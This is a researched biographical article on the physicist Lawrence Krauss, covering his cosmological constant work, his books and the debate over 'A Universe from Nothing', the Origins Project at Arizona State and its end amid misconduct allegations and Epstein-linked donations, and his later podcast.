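# Lawrence Krauss: physicist, popular science author and founder of the Origins Project

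## University career and research in physics

Lawrence Krauss, born in New York City in 1954, is a Canadian-American theoretical physicist and cosmologist. The public knows him mainly for his popular science books and, since 2019, for *The Origins Podcast*. He spent most of his career in American physics departments, the last at Arizona State University (ASU), where he also founded the Origins Project, a programme of workshops and public debates. His best-known research is a short 1995 essay in which he and the cosmologist Michael Turner argued that empty space holds most of the energy in the universe.

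Krauss grew up in Toronto and took a first-class honours degree in mathematics and physics at Carleton University in Ottawa in 1977. He received his doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1982 for his thesis *Gravitation and phase transitions in the early universe*, with Roscoe Giles as his adviser. (A phase transition here is an abrupt change in the fields that fill space as the universe cools, a little like water freezing.) The subject combines particle physics and cosmology, and Krauss continued to work where the two fields overlap. Few researchers worked in this area at the time. In *Particle Dark Matter in the 1980s and 1990s*, Turner (2026) puts the number of astronomers working on cosmology in 1980 at under 100.

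According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, Krauss was a Junior Fellow of the Harvard Society of Fellows from 1982 to 1985, then taught at Yale until 1993, first as assistant professor and from 1988 as associate professor. In 1993 he became Ambrose Swasey Professor at Case Western Reserve University in Cleveland, where he chaired the physics department until 2005. He moved to Arizona State University in August 2008. The university's announcement, ASU News' *Renowned cosmologist to champion origins initiative at ASU*, credited him with more than 250 scientific papers. The American Physical Society had given him its Lilienfeld Prize in 2001 for his contributions to understanding the early universe and for explaining physics to the public.

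### Stars older than the universe

The 1995 essay grew out of a problematic estimate of the age of the universe. The estimate uses the Hubble constant, H0, which is the present rate of cosmic expansion in kilometres per second per megaparsec (a megaparsec is about 3.3 million light years). If H0 is 80, a galaxy one megaparsec away recedes at 80 kilometres per second, and one twice as far away recedes at 160. Dividing a galaxy's distance by its speed gives a first estimate of how long ago everything was in one place. This equals 1/H0, or 12.2 billion years if H0 is 80.

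That guess is too high for a universe of matter, because gravity slows the expansion. Galaxies moved apart faster in the past, so they needed less time to reach their present distances. The difference depends on the density of the universe, which cosmologists express as a fraction, Ω, of the critical density at which large-scale geometry is Euclidean, or flat. In a flat universe, the fractions for all its components add up to one. If a flat universe contains only matter, its age is exactly two thirds of 1/H0.

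By the early 1990s, several methods were converging on a Hubble constant (H0) near 80, which implied that a flat universe containing only matter would be about 8 billion years old. The oldest known stars, found in dense groups called globular clusters, seemed to be 16 billion years old, give or take 3 billion. Without the assumption of flatness, a universe with matter at only 20 per cent of the critical density would be 10.4 billion years old, which was still too young.

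One possible solution was a cosmological constant, a term in Einstein's equations that gives empty space a fixed energy density and speeds up the expansion. A universe with a cosmological constant expanded more slowly in the past than a matter-only universe with the same H0 today, so it is older. Dark energy is the later, more general name for whatever is making cosmic expansion accelerate; the cosmological constant is the simplest candidate. The constant had a poor reputation because Einstein had used it to keep his model universe static and then disowned it, and Hermann Bondi, Thomas Gold and Fred Hoyle had revived it to solve an earlier age crisis that later went away.

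### The 1995 argument

Krauss and Turner, in *The Cosmological Constant Is Back*, proposed a third attempt. They began with the ages. For a flat universe of matter and a cosmological constant, with shares ΩM and ΩΛ of the critical density,

age = (2 / (3 H0 √ΩΛ)) × arcsinh √(ΩΛ/ΩM)

In Krauss and Turner's example, H0 is 80, ΩM is 0.2 and ΩΛ is 0.8. The ratio ΩΛ/ΩM is 4, its square root is 2, and arcsinh 2 is 1.444. Multiplying this by the factor in front, 2/(3 × 0.894) or 0.745 in units of 1/H0, gives an age of 1.076/H0. That is about 13.2 billion years, compared with about 8.1 billion for matter alone (Krauss and Turner round this to 8.2).

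Krauss and Turner next considered the clustering of galaxies. In 1992 scientists working with the COBE satellite had found temperature variations of about 30 millionths of a degree in the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the hot early universe. Those variations trace the small differences in density from which galaxies later grew, and the amount of clustering expected today depends on ΩM multiplied by H0. Galaxy surveys matched the clustering extrapolated from the COBE data if matter made up 30 to 40 per cent of the critical density and H0 lay between 70 and 80. An H0 near 30, extra radiation, or a small admixture of neutrinos with mass could also explain the clustering. Krauss and Turner rejected the first because measured values of H0 were far from 30, and the others because they made the universe too young.

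Another argument came from the amount of matter in the universe. The nuclear reactions of the first minutes after the Big Bang limit ordinary matter to roughly 1.5 to 3.5 per cent of the critical density (for a Hubble constant of 80). X-rays from hot gas in large galaxy clusters show what fraction of a cluster's mass is ordinary matter. If clusters are a fair sample of the universe, the two figures together put the total amount of matter at 10 to 40 per cent of the critical density. A flat universe therefore needed some other form of energy that does not clump.

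The universe that fit all these observations had 30 to 40 per cent of the critical density in matter, 60 to 70 per cent in a cosmological constant, and a Hubble constant of 70 to 80 km/s/Mpc. Krauss and Turner stressed that one bad measurement would not remove the need for a cosmological constant; at least two of the main observations would have to be wrong.

The argument had weaknesses. It relied on a flat universe, which nobody had yet measured. Flatness was a prediction of inflation, the theory that the very early universe briefly expanded extremely fast. The worked example also makes the case look somewhat stronger than it was, since its 20 per cent of matter is below Krauss and Turner's own best fit. The middle of their preferred range (ΩM of 0.35, H0 of 75) gives an age of only 12.0 billion years, and the most favourable corner (0.3 and 70) gives 13.5 billion. Even the higher figure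 is barely compatible with stars aged 16 ± 3 billion years, plus the billion or so they needed to form. On the 1995 numbers, the cosmological constant therefore greatly reduced the age problem but did not quite solve it. Particle theory also had no explanation for the constant's size. A naive estimate of the energy of empty space exceeded the required value by a factor of about 10 to the power 122, which Krauss and Turner acknowledged as a fundamental difficulty.

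Krauss and Turner cited several forerunners, including a 1984 paper of their own with Gary Steigman. *Evidence of Dark Energy Prior to its Discovery* (Marcy, 2025) reviews the sequence. In 1990, George Efstathiou and colleagues proposed that a cosmological constant might supply as much as 80 per cent of the critical density. Sean Carroll, William Press and Edwin Turner examined much the same problem in a 1992 review and doubted that it existed, but measurements improved quickly after that. In 1993, Kevin Krisciunas argued for a positive constant from stellar ages. Krauss and Turner added the joint case. They plotted several constraints together, identified one small region that satisfied them all, and made a claim about how many errors it would take to avoid that result.

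Jeremiah Ostriker and Paul Steinhardt reached nearly the same result a few months later, with ΩΛ at 0.65 ± 0.1. They were more cautious, acknowledging that the observations did not yet rule out an open universe, one with too little density to be flat. The agreement between the two pairs of theorists offers some reassurance about their reasoning, but it is weaker evidence about the universe because both pairs relied on largely the same data.

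### A retreat and then the supernovae

Two years later, Krauss helped undermine the strongest part of the argument. Better distances to nearby stars from the Hipparcos satellite implied that globular clusters were farther away than astronomers had thought, so their stars were brighter and therefore younger. In *The End of the Age Problem* (1997), Krauss reported that the lower limit on cluster ages had fallen from 12.1 to 9.6 billion years. A flat universe containing only matter could now be old enough, provided H0 was no higher than 66. Clustering and estimates of the amount of matter still strongly disfavored that model, but for the first time the data allowed a wider range of possibilities for an open universe than for a flat one with a cosmological constant. An early supernova study also set a preliminary upper limit of 0.49 on ΩΛ.

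Krauss still favored a cosmological constant, now on theoretical grounds. He argued that inflation gave a physical reason to expect a flat universe, whereas no known principle required the constant to be zero. He also named the measurements that would settle the question, including observations of distant supernovae.

In 1998 two teams were using type Ia supernovae, exploding stars of nearly standard brightness, to measure how fast cosmic expansion was slowing down, and both found that it was speeding up. Krauss and Turner's 1995 essay had already described a universe that implied this, and gave its negative deceleration in a footnote. In 2000 a balloon-borne experiment called BOOMERanG showed that the universe is flat to within the experiment's errors, as the essay had assumed on the basis of inflation. Current values are about 0.31 for ΩM and 0.69 for ΩΛ, within the essay's range. Leaders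 of the supernova teams received the 2011 Nobel Prize in Physics.

Three decades later, Turner, who co-wrote the essay, recalled being surprised that it had even a mildly positive reception, given the history of the idea. It won third prize in the Gravity Research Foundation's 1995 essay competition.

Marcy goes further on behalf of the pre-1998 theorists, claiming that by 1996 the measurements left less than a 2.5 per cent probability that the cosmological constant was zero. That seems too generous, because the figure rests on cluster ages from before Hipparcos, which contained an error that nobody had yet allowed for. A weaker form of the argument still holds with modern numbers. The oldest clusters imply a universe at least 12.5 billion years old, with an uncertainty of about 0.6 billion, while expansion without a cosmological constant gives 11.25 billion. This discrepancy of roughly two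 standard deviations is enough to make the constant a good bet in 1995, but not enough to count as a discovery. Marcy also wonders whether the essay emboldened the supernova teams to take the constant seriously, but offers only the timing as support.

### Running the universe forward

In some of his later papers, Krauss assumed an accelerating universe and examined the consequences for the far future. In *The Return of a Static Universe and the End of Cosmology* (2007), he and Robert Scherrer considered what astronomers could still find out in 100 billion years or more. They traced how each line of evidence on which modern cosmology is based would disappear, including the observed expansion, the microwave background and the abundances of light elements made in the Big Bang.

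Gravity will hold together the Milky Way, Andromeda and their small neighbours, which will merge into a single galaxy. All galaxies farther away will pass beyond a horizon, their light stretched until nobody can detect it, leaving no receding galaxies to observe. The background radiation will stretch too. At 100 billion years, its peak wavelength will be about a metre and its intensity a trillion times weaker. Before the universe reaches 50 times its present age, the waves will be so long that the thin gas inside the galaxy blocks them. Meanwhile, stars will have made so much helium and destroyed so much deuterium that the original proportions will be hard to recover.

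Theory would not help these astronomers either. General relativity implies an expanding or contracting universe only if matter is spread evenly through space, and they would see one galaxy surrounded by emptiness. They could work out from the stars that their galaxy had a finite age, but would probably conclude that it sat in a static void, as astronomers believed around 1900. All of this assumes that dark energy stays constant. Krauss and Scherrer added a note crediting Tony Rothman and George Ellis with raising the general question in 1987.

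### A wrong bet on the Higgs boson

Krauss also worked on particle physics. In the 1980s he, Mark Srednicki and Frank Wilczek showed that dark matter particles annihilating inside the Earth might give off detectable neutrinos. He guessed wrong about the Higgs boson, the visible sign of a field that fills space and gives mass to other particles, including the heavy carriers of the weak nuclear force. Physicists at the European laboratory CERN announced in July 2012 that they had found a particle that looked very much like it. The following month, in Arizona PBS's *Lawrence Krauss on Physics* (2012), Krauss said he had been betting against its existence. An invisible field throughout nature had seemed to him too easy an explanation.

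This was a judgement of taste, like the one in 1997, when the data were ambiguous and he relied on his sense of what a good theory looks like. He turned out to be right that time. One correct judgement and one mistaken one are too few to reveal much about his instincts, but he had described the experimental tests in the first case and promptly accepted the result in the second.

### The limits of computation

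In *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), Krauss and Glenn Starkman calculated that no civilisation could process more than 1.35 × 10^120 bits of information in the whole future of an accelerating universe.

The universe's accelerating expansion creates a horizon, a distance beyond which nothing can ever reach an observer. Suppose a civilisation sends out machines at nearly the speed of light to convert matter into radiation and beam the energy home. Machines that go more than halfway to the horizon can never get a signal back, so only an eighth of the volume is usable. Expansion also weakens the returning radiation, reducing the energy by another factor of eight on average. That leaves one sixty-fourth of the energy in matter within the horizon, about 3.5 × 10^67 joules. An accelerating universe also has a minimum temperature, extremely low but above zero, and the temperature sets the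 minimum energy needed to process a bit. Dividing the energy supply by the energy needed per bit gives the limit on how many bits can be processed. Leaving the computers spread out and sending home only their results lowers that number by a factor of about six, because each machine loses contact before it can finish.

From this Krauss and Starkman concluded that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, cannot continue for more than 600 years. They do not show the calculation, but 10^120 is about 400 doublings, which would take 600 years at 18 months each. At two years each, they would take about 800. These figures are upper limits, and growth could stop sooner. Seth Lloyd, whose earlier work they cited, had already pointed out in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that Moore's law is "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature". Their figure of 10^120 also happens to be close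 to the one in Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe*, which gives 10^120 as the maximum number of operations the universe can have performed so far.

Krauss and Starkman suggested that if consciousness is a form of computation, it too must have a finite future in such a universe. They added that nobody understands how consciousness relates to computational complexity. The paper uses thermodynamics and general relativity throughout. It treats a computer as a supply of energy at a certain temperature, so the bound applies equally to a pocket calculator and a neural network and has no bearing on what either could learn to do. When ASU News asked about his research in 2008, Krauss talked about gravitational waves from the Big Bang, the stability of the universe, dark energy and dark matter. These papers suggest that his expertise is in cosmology and particle physics, and none of them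 deals with machine learning.

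## The popular books and the dispute over a universe from nothing

Krauss published *The Physics of Star Trek* in 1995. The book reached far more people than the cosmological constant essay, published the same year, and sold more than 200,000 copies in the United States. Stephen Hawking wrote the foreword. The publisher had first suggested the idea as a joke. Krauss dismissed it, then decided that the television series might get people interested in real physics.

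He takes a device from the series, works out what it would have to do physically, and estimates the energy, information or force it would need under known laws. Some of the estimates are discouraging but don't rule the device out. Ben Stein, a science writer who reviewed the book for the American Physical Society's newspaper in 1996, cited the starship's fusion engines, which would have to burn 81 times the ship's mass in hydrogen to approach the speed of light. If the ship also had to stop, it would need to set out with a total mass more than 6,000 times its mass without fuel, because the engines would first have to accelerate the braking fuel too.

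### Beaming up a person

The transporter takes a person apart in one place and rebuilds them in another. The book's calculation, quoted in the forum thread *The Transporter in Star Trek vs. the Warlord Teleporter*, assumes a light adult of 50 kilograms, or about 10^28 atoms. By Einstein's formula E = mc², converting all of that matter into energy would release

50 kg × (3 × 10^8 m/s)² = 4.5 × 10^18 joules.

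A one-megaton hydrogen bomb releases about 4.2 × 10^15 joules, so one passenger is equivalent to more than a thousand of them.

Sending only a description of the person would avoid the explosion but require a great deal of data. In Scientific American's *The Final Frontier* (2009), Krauss said that storing it on 100-gigabyte hard drives would take a stack reaching about a third of the way to the centre of the Milky Way. That seems too high. At one kilobyte per atom, the description takes 10^31 bytes, or 10^20 drives. If each drive is 2.5 centimetres thick, the stack is about 260 light years long, whereas a third of the way to the centre is nearly 9,000. Even this smaller amount of data would take about 1,800 times the age of the universe to send at 100 gigabits a second.

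Faster computers could in principle deal with that. Krauss thought the main obstacle was the uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely anyone can know both the position and the momentum of a particle, so no scanner could record a person exactly, atom by atom. The show's writers knew this and equipped their transporters with "Heisenberg compensators". Physicists have since teleported the quantum states of single atoms, but Krauss did not expect the technique to work for people.

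Stein admired the range of physics in the book but found many of the explanations confusing even on a second or third reading. He singled out negative energy, an idea that became central to Krauss's most disputed book.

### An audience for an argument about God

By 2012 Krauss also had a following for his views on religion. He had become nationally known as an opponent of creationism by appearing before Ohio's state school board in 2002 to oppose intelligent design, the claim that living things show the work of a designer. He later debated Christian apologists, including William Lane Craig and John Lennox. The documentary *The Unbelievers* (2013) followed him and the biologist Richard Dawkins around the world as they argued for atheism.

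*A Universe from Nothing* (2012) began as a 2009 lecture in Los Angeles, Krauss explained in the preface. The Richard Dawkins Foundation posted the video, which drew nearly a million views, and both atheists and theists used parts of it in their debates. Dawkins wrote an afterword comparing the book's effect on belief in the supernatural to that of *On the Origin of Species*, a comparison Krauss later called pretentious. The book became a bestseller within weeks. Its first two thirds are mostly a history of modern cosmology, including the dark energy that Krauss and Turner had argued for in 1995, and the argument about God comes later.

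### From empty space to no laws

Krauss starts with the most familiar meaning of "nothing", empty space. In quantum field theory, fields extend through all of space, and particles are excitations of those fields. The fields fluctuate even where there are no particles, and physicists describe these fluctuations as virtual particles that appear and vanish too quickly to detect directly. As a rule of thumb, a fluctuation with energy E lasts no longer than about ħ/E, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. For an electron and its antiparticle, that is less than 10^-21 seconds.

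This rule seems to exclude anything with as much energy as a universe. Krauss's answer is that gravitational energy is negative, because it takes work to pull two masses apart, and that it might cancel the positive energy of matter and radiation. In a passage that Zeringue (2012) reprinted, Krauss credited the cosmologist Alan Guth with calling this the ultimate "free lunch".

A Newtonian calculation shows how the sum could come to zero. Take a galaxy of mass m at distance r, receding at speed Hr, where H is the Hubble constant. Its energy of motion is ½mH²r². Matter of density ρ in the sphere between the galaxy and the observer pulls it back, which contributes a gravitational energy of −(4/3)πGρmr², where G is Newton's constant. The two cancel if

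ρ = 3H² / (8πG).

This is the critical density of a flat universe. In a radio interview carried by WFSU (2012), Krauss said that measurements put the universe's total energy at zero. Astronomers have measured that space is very nearly flat. Zero total energy is an interpretation of that result, and general relativity has no generally accepted definition of total energy for an expanding universe like ours.

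If the total energy really is zero, ħ/E sets no limit and a fluctuation could last indefinitely. The physicist Andrei Linde had already told the science journalist John Horgan in 1990 that the whole cosmos might have begun as a quantum fluctuation.

A fluctuation in empty space still requires space, so Krauss then considers a state with no space or time. In general relativity, the geometry of space can change. Krauss told Smithsonian that if quantum mechanics also applies to geometry, space itself could appear where there had been none. Inflation might then expand a tiny closed space until it looked as large and flat as the observed universe. Physicists have no accepted quantum theory of gravity with which to check this.

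Finally, Krauss drops the assumption of fixed laws. In many models, inflation stops in separate patches, never everywhere at once, and each patch becomes a universe that may have its own forces and particles. The laws of this universe would then be accidents that arose with it, a notion Krauss said he disliked. In *Everything and Nothing*, the writer Sam Harris (2012) asked him about a state with no laws at all. Krauss conceded that no existing model has every law, including quantum mechanics, arising along with the universe.

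The evidence gets weaker at each step. Experiments have confirmed the effects of quantum fields in empty space with great precision. The measured flatness of space and the pattern of variations in the microwave background give inflation good indirect support. The appearance of space from no space and a multiverse with varying laws are both conjecture.

Krauss was inconsistent about how much he claimed. In the preface he stressed the word "could" and warned that there might never be enough evidence to settle the matter. But he also told Harris that the laws of physics usually require something to arise from nothing, and the publisher, Simon & Schuster, promised readers that something always will.

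### Albert's objection: fields are not nothing

The best-known attack came from David Albert, a philosopher at Columbia University who has a doctorate in theoretical physics. In his New York Times review, *‘A Universe From Nothing,’ by Lawrence M. Krauss*, Albert (2012) argued that physical laws have always described how some basic stuff is arranged and how the arrangement changes. That stuff was particles for Newton and is fields in quantum field theory, and the laws do not explain where the fields came from or why there are any.

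On Albert's account, a vacuum and a room full of furniture are different arrangements of the fields. Particles can appear when the fields rearrange themselves, just as a fist appears when someone closes their fingers, and neither is creation from nothing. Only the absence of the fields would be equivalent to nothing. Albert added that finding a deeper source for the laws of quantum mechanics would only shift the question to why the world has that deeper property and not another.

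Krauss first replied in Ross Andersen's interview for The Atlantic, *Has Physics Made Philosophy and Religion Obsolete?* (2012). He called the reviewer, Albert, "moronic" and wrongly accused him of treating particles and no particles as the same thing. Albert accepted that particles can appear where there were none, and denied only that this amounts to something coming from nothing.

Soon afterwards, in *The Consolation of Philosophy* (2012), Krauss apologised to any philosophers he had unjustly offended and made a better case. He wrote that Albert had considered only one version of nothing, empty space. He also rejected the claim that physics can never determine which particles and fields exist. In spontaneous symmetry breaking, fields settle into one of several possible states, and that state determines which particles are stable and which forces act over long distances. String theory might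 similarly explain why space has three large dimensions.

This does weaken part of the review. Albert had written that the laws do not explain why the world contains the particular kinds of fields it does, and part of that may turn out to be a question for physics. (String theory is awkward support for Krauss here, since he had long doubted that it describes the real world.) But symmetry breaking requires fields and laws to begin with. The same problem affects the state without space or time. Krauss told Andersen that he was applying quantum mechanics to that state, but that he did not know which laws had existed then. So Albert's central point stands, because each mechanism Krauss offers starts from some laws and cannot explain why there are any.

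Krauss also argued that this is the wrong question. He thought "why" questions about nature usually turn out to be "how" questions, and that physics has made progress on how a universe of stars and people could arise from a state with no particles or space. When Andersen asked whether the book's title implied that questions about origins were over, Krauss denied claiming this. "I don't ever claim to resolve that infinite regress", he said of the endless series of whys, and he pointed out that the preface had discussed it. He described the title question as a hook for readers. This was a large concession, because the book's subtitle, *Why There Is Something Rather Than Nothing*, has no question mark and reads as a promise to explain.

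### Ellis's objection: nobody can test it

George Ellis, a cosmologist who wrote *The Large Scale Structure of Space-Time* with Hawking, mainly questioned whether the book was science. In a 2014 interview with Horgan, *Physicist George Ellis Knocks Physicists for Knocking Philosophy, Falsification, Free Will*, Ellis agreed with Albert that Krauss presupposes a great deal, including quantum fields and the symmetries of particle physics, without saying how these could have existed before the universe. He also asked what observation could confirm Krauss's account. He argued that nobody can collect evidence about what preceded space and time, so Krauss was offering philosophical speculation while dismissing philosophy.

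A year later Krauss told Horgan that no real physicist had objected to the book. When Horgan mentioned Ellis, Krauss replied that Ellis was now a "theologian". In *Is Lawrence Krauss a Physicist, or Just a Bad Philosopher?* (2015), Horgan pointed out that Ellis, a Quaker, does write about religion but had also co-written more than a dozen physics papers in the previous five years. Ellis's beliefs also have no bearing on whether the theory is testable.

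Krauss had given more substantial answers in 2012. Replying to similar criticism from Horgan, he said he had made no definitive claims, and that the flatness of the universe and the fluctuations in the microwave background were real discoveries that made his ideas more credible. He also told Andersen how physicists might test for a multiverse indirectly. Suppose a fundamental theory explained why there are four forces and why the proton is about two thousand times heavier than the electron, and correctly predicted everything else anyone can observe. If it also predicted other universes, that would be good evidence for them, even though nobody could see them.

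The appeal to flatness is weak because inflation makes space look flat whatever came before, so a universe that began from nothing could look the same today as one that began from some earlier state. The indirect test is more promising, and Ellis's claim that such evidence is impossible may be too strong. But physicists do not have the theory that the test requires, so for now Ellis is right that the last part of the book is speculation.

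### Words and physics

Much of the quarrel was about the word "nothing", as the mathematical physicist Peter Woit pointed out in *Nothingness Smackdown* on the day Albert's review appeared. Albert and Krauss agree that particles can appear in a vacuum, but they disagree about whether a vacuum should be called "nothing", which no experiment could settle. If Krauss had promised only to explain how space and matter might arise from a state without either, Albert would have had much less to object to.

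Two open questions in physics are whether space can appear where there was none and whether the laws differ from one universe to another. Answering them would still not explain why there are any laws. The physicist Sean Carroll, a friend of both men, asked in *A Universe from Nothing?* (2012) whether modern cosmology could help with that and answered "in a word: no". Krauss's remark about the regress puts him closer to Carroll's view than the title of his own book suggests.

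Opinion of the book did not divide neatly between believers and atheists. The biologist Jerry Coyne, an atheist who enjoyed Krauss's lectures, wrote in *David Albert pans Lawrence Krauss’s new book* (2012) that he found the book awkwardly written and sometimes baffling. The reviewer for Skeptical Inquirer thought the explanations of the science were first-rate and well worth reading, but was less impressed by the rhetoric against philosophy and theology.

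### Other books and prizes

*Hiding in the Mirror* (2005), about the long fascination with extra dimensions, presents Krauss's doubts about string theory. *Quantum Man* (2011) is a scientific biography of Richard Feynman, and *The Greatest Story Ever Told—So Far* (2017) tells how physicists arrived at the present theory of particles and forces. *The Physics of Climate Change* (2021) explains the basic science of global warming to general readers. For his work with the public, Krauss received the American Institute of Physics' Andrew Gemant Award (2001) and Science Writing Award (2002), the American Association of Physics Teachers' Oersted Medal (2004) and the National Science Board's Public Service Medal (2012).

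Krauss also edited *The War on Science* (2025), whose 39 contributors, among them Dawkins, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Alan Sokal, argue that diversity programmes, ideological conformity and campaigns against dissenting academics threaten free inquiry from within universities. Critics objected that the book appeared while the Trump administration was cancelling research grants and proposing deep cuts to federal science agencies, which they considered a far greater danger. This is a fair objection to the title, which implies that the book covers attacks on science in general, but it does not refute the individual essays, since universities can face pressure from inside and outside at once.

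## The Origins Project at Arizona State, its end, and the podcast

ASU hired Krauss in 2008 to start the Origins Project, which he ran while writing *Quantum Man* and *A Universe from Nothing*. The university already had an Institute of Human Origins, and a centre for fundamental science under the physicist Paul Davies. Krauss wanted to connect their work with research on galaxies, planets, consciousness and culture. ASU's president, Michael Crow, also wanted the project to cover the future, telling ASU News that the only origins anyone can truly observe are those still to come.

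In *The Science of Origins*, Krauss (2009) set out two aims for the project. The first was to bring together people from different disciplines, in case a broader view helped with questions such as how life began or how human institutions develop. The second was to gather enough experts from a single field to make progress on that field's own problems. The project's scope was very broad, and his list of questions ranged from the laws of physics to the origin of disease and future technologies.

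Teaching developed more slowly. Krauss had hoped for a kind of origins major that combined science with the humanities. Four years later the project was still working on an online course and considering a wider curriculum.

### Closed workshops and Great Debates

The project opened with a symposium in April 2009. About 80 scholars, among them physicists, psychologists and philosophers, spent three days on panels. Krauss dropped the usual prepared talks so that specialists would have to explain themselves to people from other fields. Edge's *Lawrence Krauss* (2009) lists the philosopher Patricia Churchland, the geneticist Craig Venter and the cosmologist Alan Guth among the participants. About 3,000 people paid to hear 12 hours of public talks, and 1,000 inner-city high-school students stayed for two hours at an event with three Nobel laureates.

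Krauss wrote that the results exceeded his wildest expectations. The attendance figures support him on public interest, but his scientific examples are more modest. One was that the earliest modern humans probably lived in a very small colony on an African beach. This matters to people who study inherited disease because a small founding group passes on only a narrow sample of genes. A medical geneticist could usefully learn this from an anthropologist, but it is a question for later research, not a result of the meeting.

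Later events often paired a closed workshop with a public "Great Debate" on the same subject, usually in ASU's Gammage Auditorium. In March 2012 microbiologists, historians and psychologists met for three days to discuss xenophobia. Bert Hölldobler, who studies ants, lectured on how they alternate between altruism and war, and showed film of them posturing before raiding another colony. Seven speakers then debated the subject in public, including the economist Jeffrey Sachs, the primatologist Frans de Waal, the physicist Freeman Dyson and the neuroscientist Rebecca Saxe.

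The ASU Origins Project (2012) later reported that a paper arising from the workshop was in progress. In its newsletter, the project also called xenophobia an evolutionary trait that has become maladaptive. That seems too confident, since hostility between ant colonies is poor evidence about prejudice between human groups.

In February 2013, Krauss and Wally Broecker, a pioneer of climate science, organised a workshop on climate. At the Great Debate that month, Broecker, the climate scientists James Hansen and Susan Solomon, and others discussed whether governments should concentrate on cutting emissions or on removing carbon dioxide from the air. One panellist, Klaus Lackner, had developed an artificial "leaf" for removing the gas. According to the ASU Origins Project (2013), many of the workshop's participants signed a public opinion paper urging investment in research on carbon sequestration,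 the capture and storage of carbon dioxide.

The project covered many other subjects, including machine intelligence (in 2014 and 2017) and deception (with two magicians on the panel). It also promoted Krauss's own work. In February 2012, a month after *A Universe from Nothing* came out, he and Richard Dawkins sold out Gammage with a conversation about something coming from nothing. The event was the first of a speaking tour. A year later, the project hosted a test screening of their documentary, *The Unbelievers*.

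By 2015–16 the project was holding ten public events a year, twice as many as the year before, with a total attendance of 7,000. It had also begun posting material from its closed workshops online, starting with a 2014 meeting on violence led by Steven Pinker. Five undergraduates received research awards of $10,000 each.

It is hard to tell from an opinion paper and an article in progress how much research the workshops produced. The project's effect on hiring is clearer. The Nobel laureates Frank Wilczek and Sidney Altman joined the ASU faculty in May 2016 after several visits as guests of the project. According to the project's *Origins Project Newsletter* (2016), both said they joined because of their friendship with Krauss and their connection to the project.

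The public events were changing too. Four of the newsletter's seven highlights for 2015–16 were "dialogues", in which Krauss talked on stage with one guest, a format close to that of his later podcast. The guests were the philosopher Peter Singer, the broadcaster Hugh Downs, the actor Johnny Depp, and Mariette DiChristina, the editor of Scientific American.

### The end of his directorship

In February 2018 BuzzFeed News published allegations of sexual misconduct against Krauss, and ASU put him on paid leave. The State Press (2018), ASU's student newspaper, reported that a university investigation found he had violated its sexual harassment policy by grabbing a woman's breast at a convention. Krauss said on 2 August that the university had decided not to renew his appointment as director when it expired in July. ASU confirmed to KTAR News that he no longer held the post (*ASU professor accused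 of sexual misconduct removed from research unit*, 2018).

Krauss disputed the allegations, saying he had never harassed or assaulted anyone. Why Evolution Is True (2018), Jerry Coyne's blog, relayed a State Press report that a dean had recommended dismissing Krauss and that Krauss was appealing. In October he announced that he would retire in May 2019, and the university closed its review.

Krauss and ASU disagreed about the dismissal procedure, according to Physics World's *Allegation-hit physicist Lawrence Krauss announces retirement* (2018). Krauss said he could have tested his accusers' credibility only by first agreeing to be dismissed. ASU replied that he could have had a hearing, with witnesses and cross-examination, before it made a final decision on dismissal.

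By then ASU had moved the project into its Interplanetary Initiative, under the planetary scientist Lindy Elkins-Tanton, and the Origins name disappeared. Wilczek was still a professor at ASU in July 2019.

### Who paid for the project

The Origins Project had drawn money from many sources. Other parts of the university co-sponsored workshops, and a retired professor, Norman Perrill, endowed a scholarship. Supporters could give $118, a dollar for each known element, and receive recordings of the 2009 symposium. For $2,500 they got four tickets to a members' lunch or reception with well-known scientists. The project also co-sponsored a luxury cruise around the Galápagos in 2014, with talks by Krauss and the anthropologist Bill Kimbel, and another to Antarctica in 2015.

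Donations to the project from two sources attracted attention after Krauss had left. A foundation belonging to Jeffrey Epstein, the financier who pleaded guilty in 2008 to soliciting prostitution and procuring a minor for prostitution, gave $250,000 between 2010 and 2017. Leon and Debra Black gave $2 million in 2014 and 2015. ASU confirmed the Blacks' gift to The State Press for its article *ASU's Origins Project received $2 million from associates of Jeffrey Epstein* (2019).

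Krauss had publicly defended Epstein in 2011, saying he would believe him over other people, in remarks quoted by The State Press (2019). Documents released in 2025 and 2026 showed that their relationship went beyond donations. The two men exchanged more than five dozen emails, according to Scientific American's *Jeffrey Epstein E-mails Reveal Depth of Ties to High-Profile Scientists* (2025), and Krauss asked Epstein how to respond to the misconduct allegations. The files also suggest that a project board meeting planned for the Virgin Islands in 2010 fell through after Epstein said he was disappointed with its organisation, according to NPR's report on Michigan Public, *Epstein used his ties to Nobel laureate scientists to try to rebuild* (2026). Krauss told NPR that he had never seen the other side of Epstein.

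### The foundation and the podcast

In January 2019, a few months before he retired from ASU, Krauss became president of a new non-profit, the Origins Project Foundation. It was originally meant to hold public discussions on science, culture and social issues. *The Origins Podcast* launched on 21 June 2019, and its first guests included the comedian Ricky Gervais and the linguist Noam Chomsky.

Most of the interviews resemble the ASU dialogues but have no live audience and can run much longer. In December 2025 Krauss talked for nearly two and a half hours with Martin Reeves of the BCG Henderson Institute, a business think tank, about the history of the "like" button. Krauss admitted that he had at first wondered why anyone would write a whole book about it. Reeves answered that the button had no single inventor, and that many people's small technical choices had together changed advertising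 and social media.

Krauss also publishes a newsletter on Substack called *Critical Mass*, a title he had used for a column in *Scientific American* that began in 2009. The podcast's audio is free. Paying subscribers to the newsletter also get video without advertisements, and their money supports the foundation, as Krauss explains in *The Origins Podcast with Lawrence Krauss*. The foundation also sells trips, as the university project did, and advertised a week of sailing in Greece for July 2026.

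In the series "What's New in Science", Krauss and the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder each bring recent stories and argue about them for roughly an hour. Hossenfelder opened the November 2025 episode with a press release promising a quantum computer with a million qubits (the quantum version of bits), which she thought highly suspect. Krauss criticized a magazine article about progress towards a warp drive, objecting that the drive would need negative energy, a subject he had written about in *The Physics of Star Trek*. At the end of December they discussed new evidence from CERN that the Higgs boson can decay into a pair of muons, heavier relatives of the electron. Krauss, who had once bet against the particle, called the result a remarkable confirmation of the standard theory.

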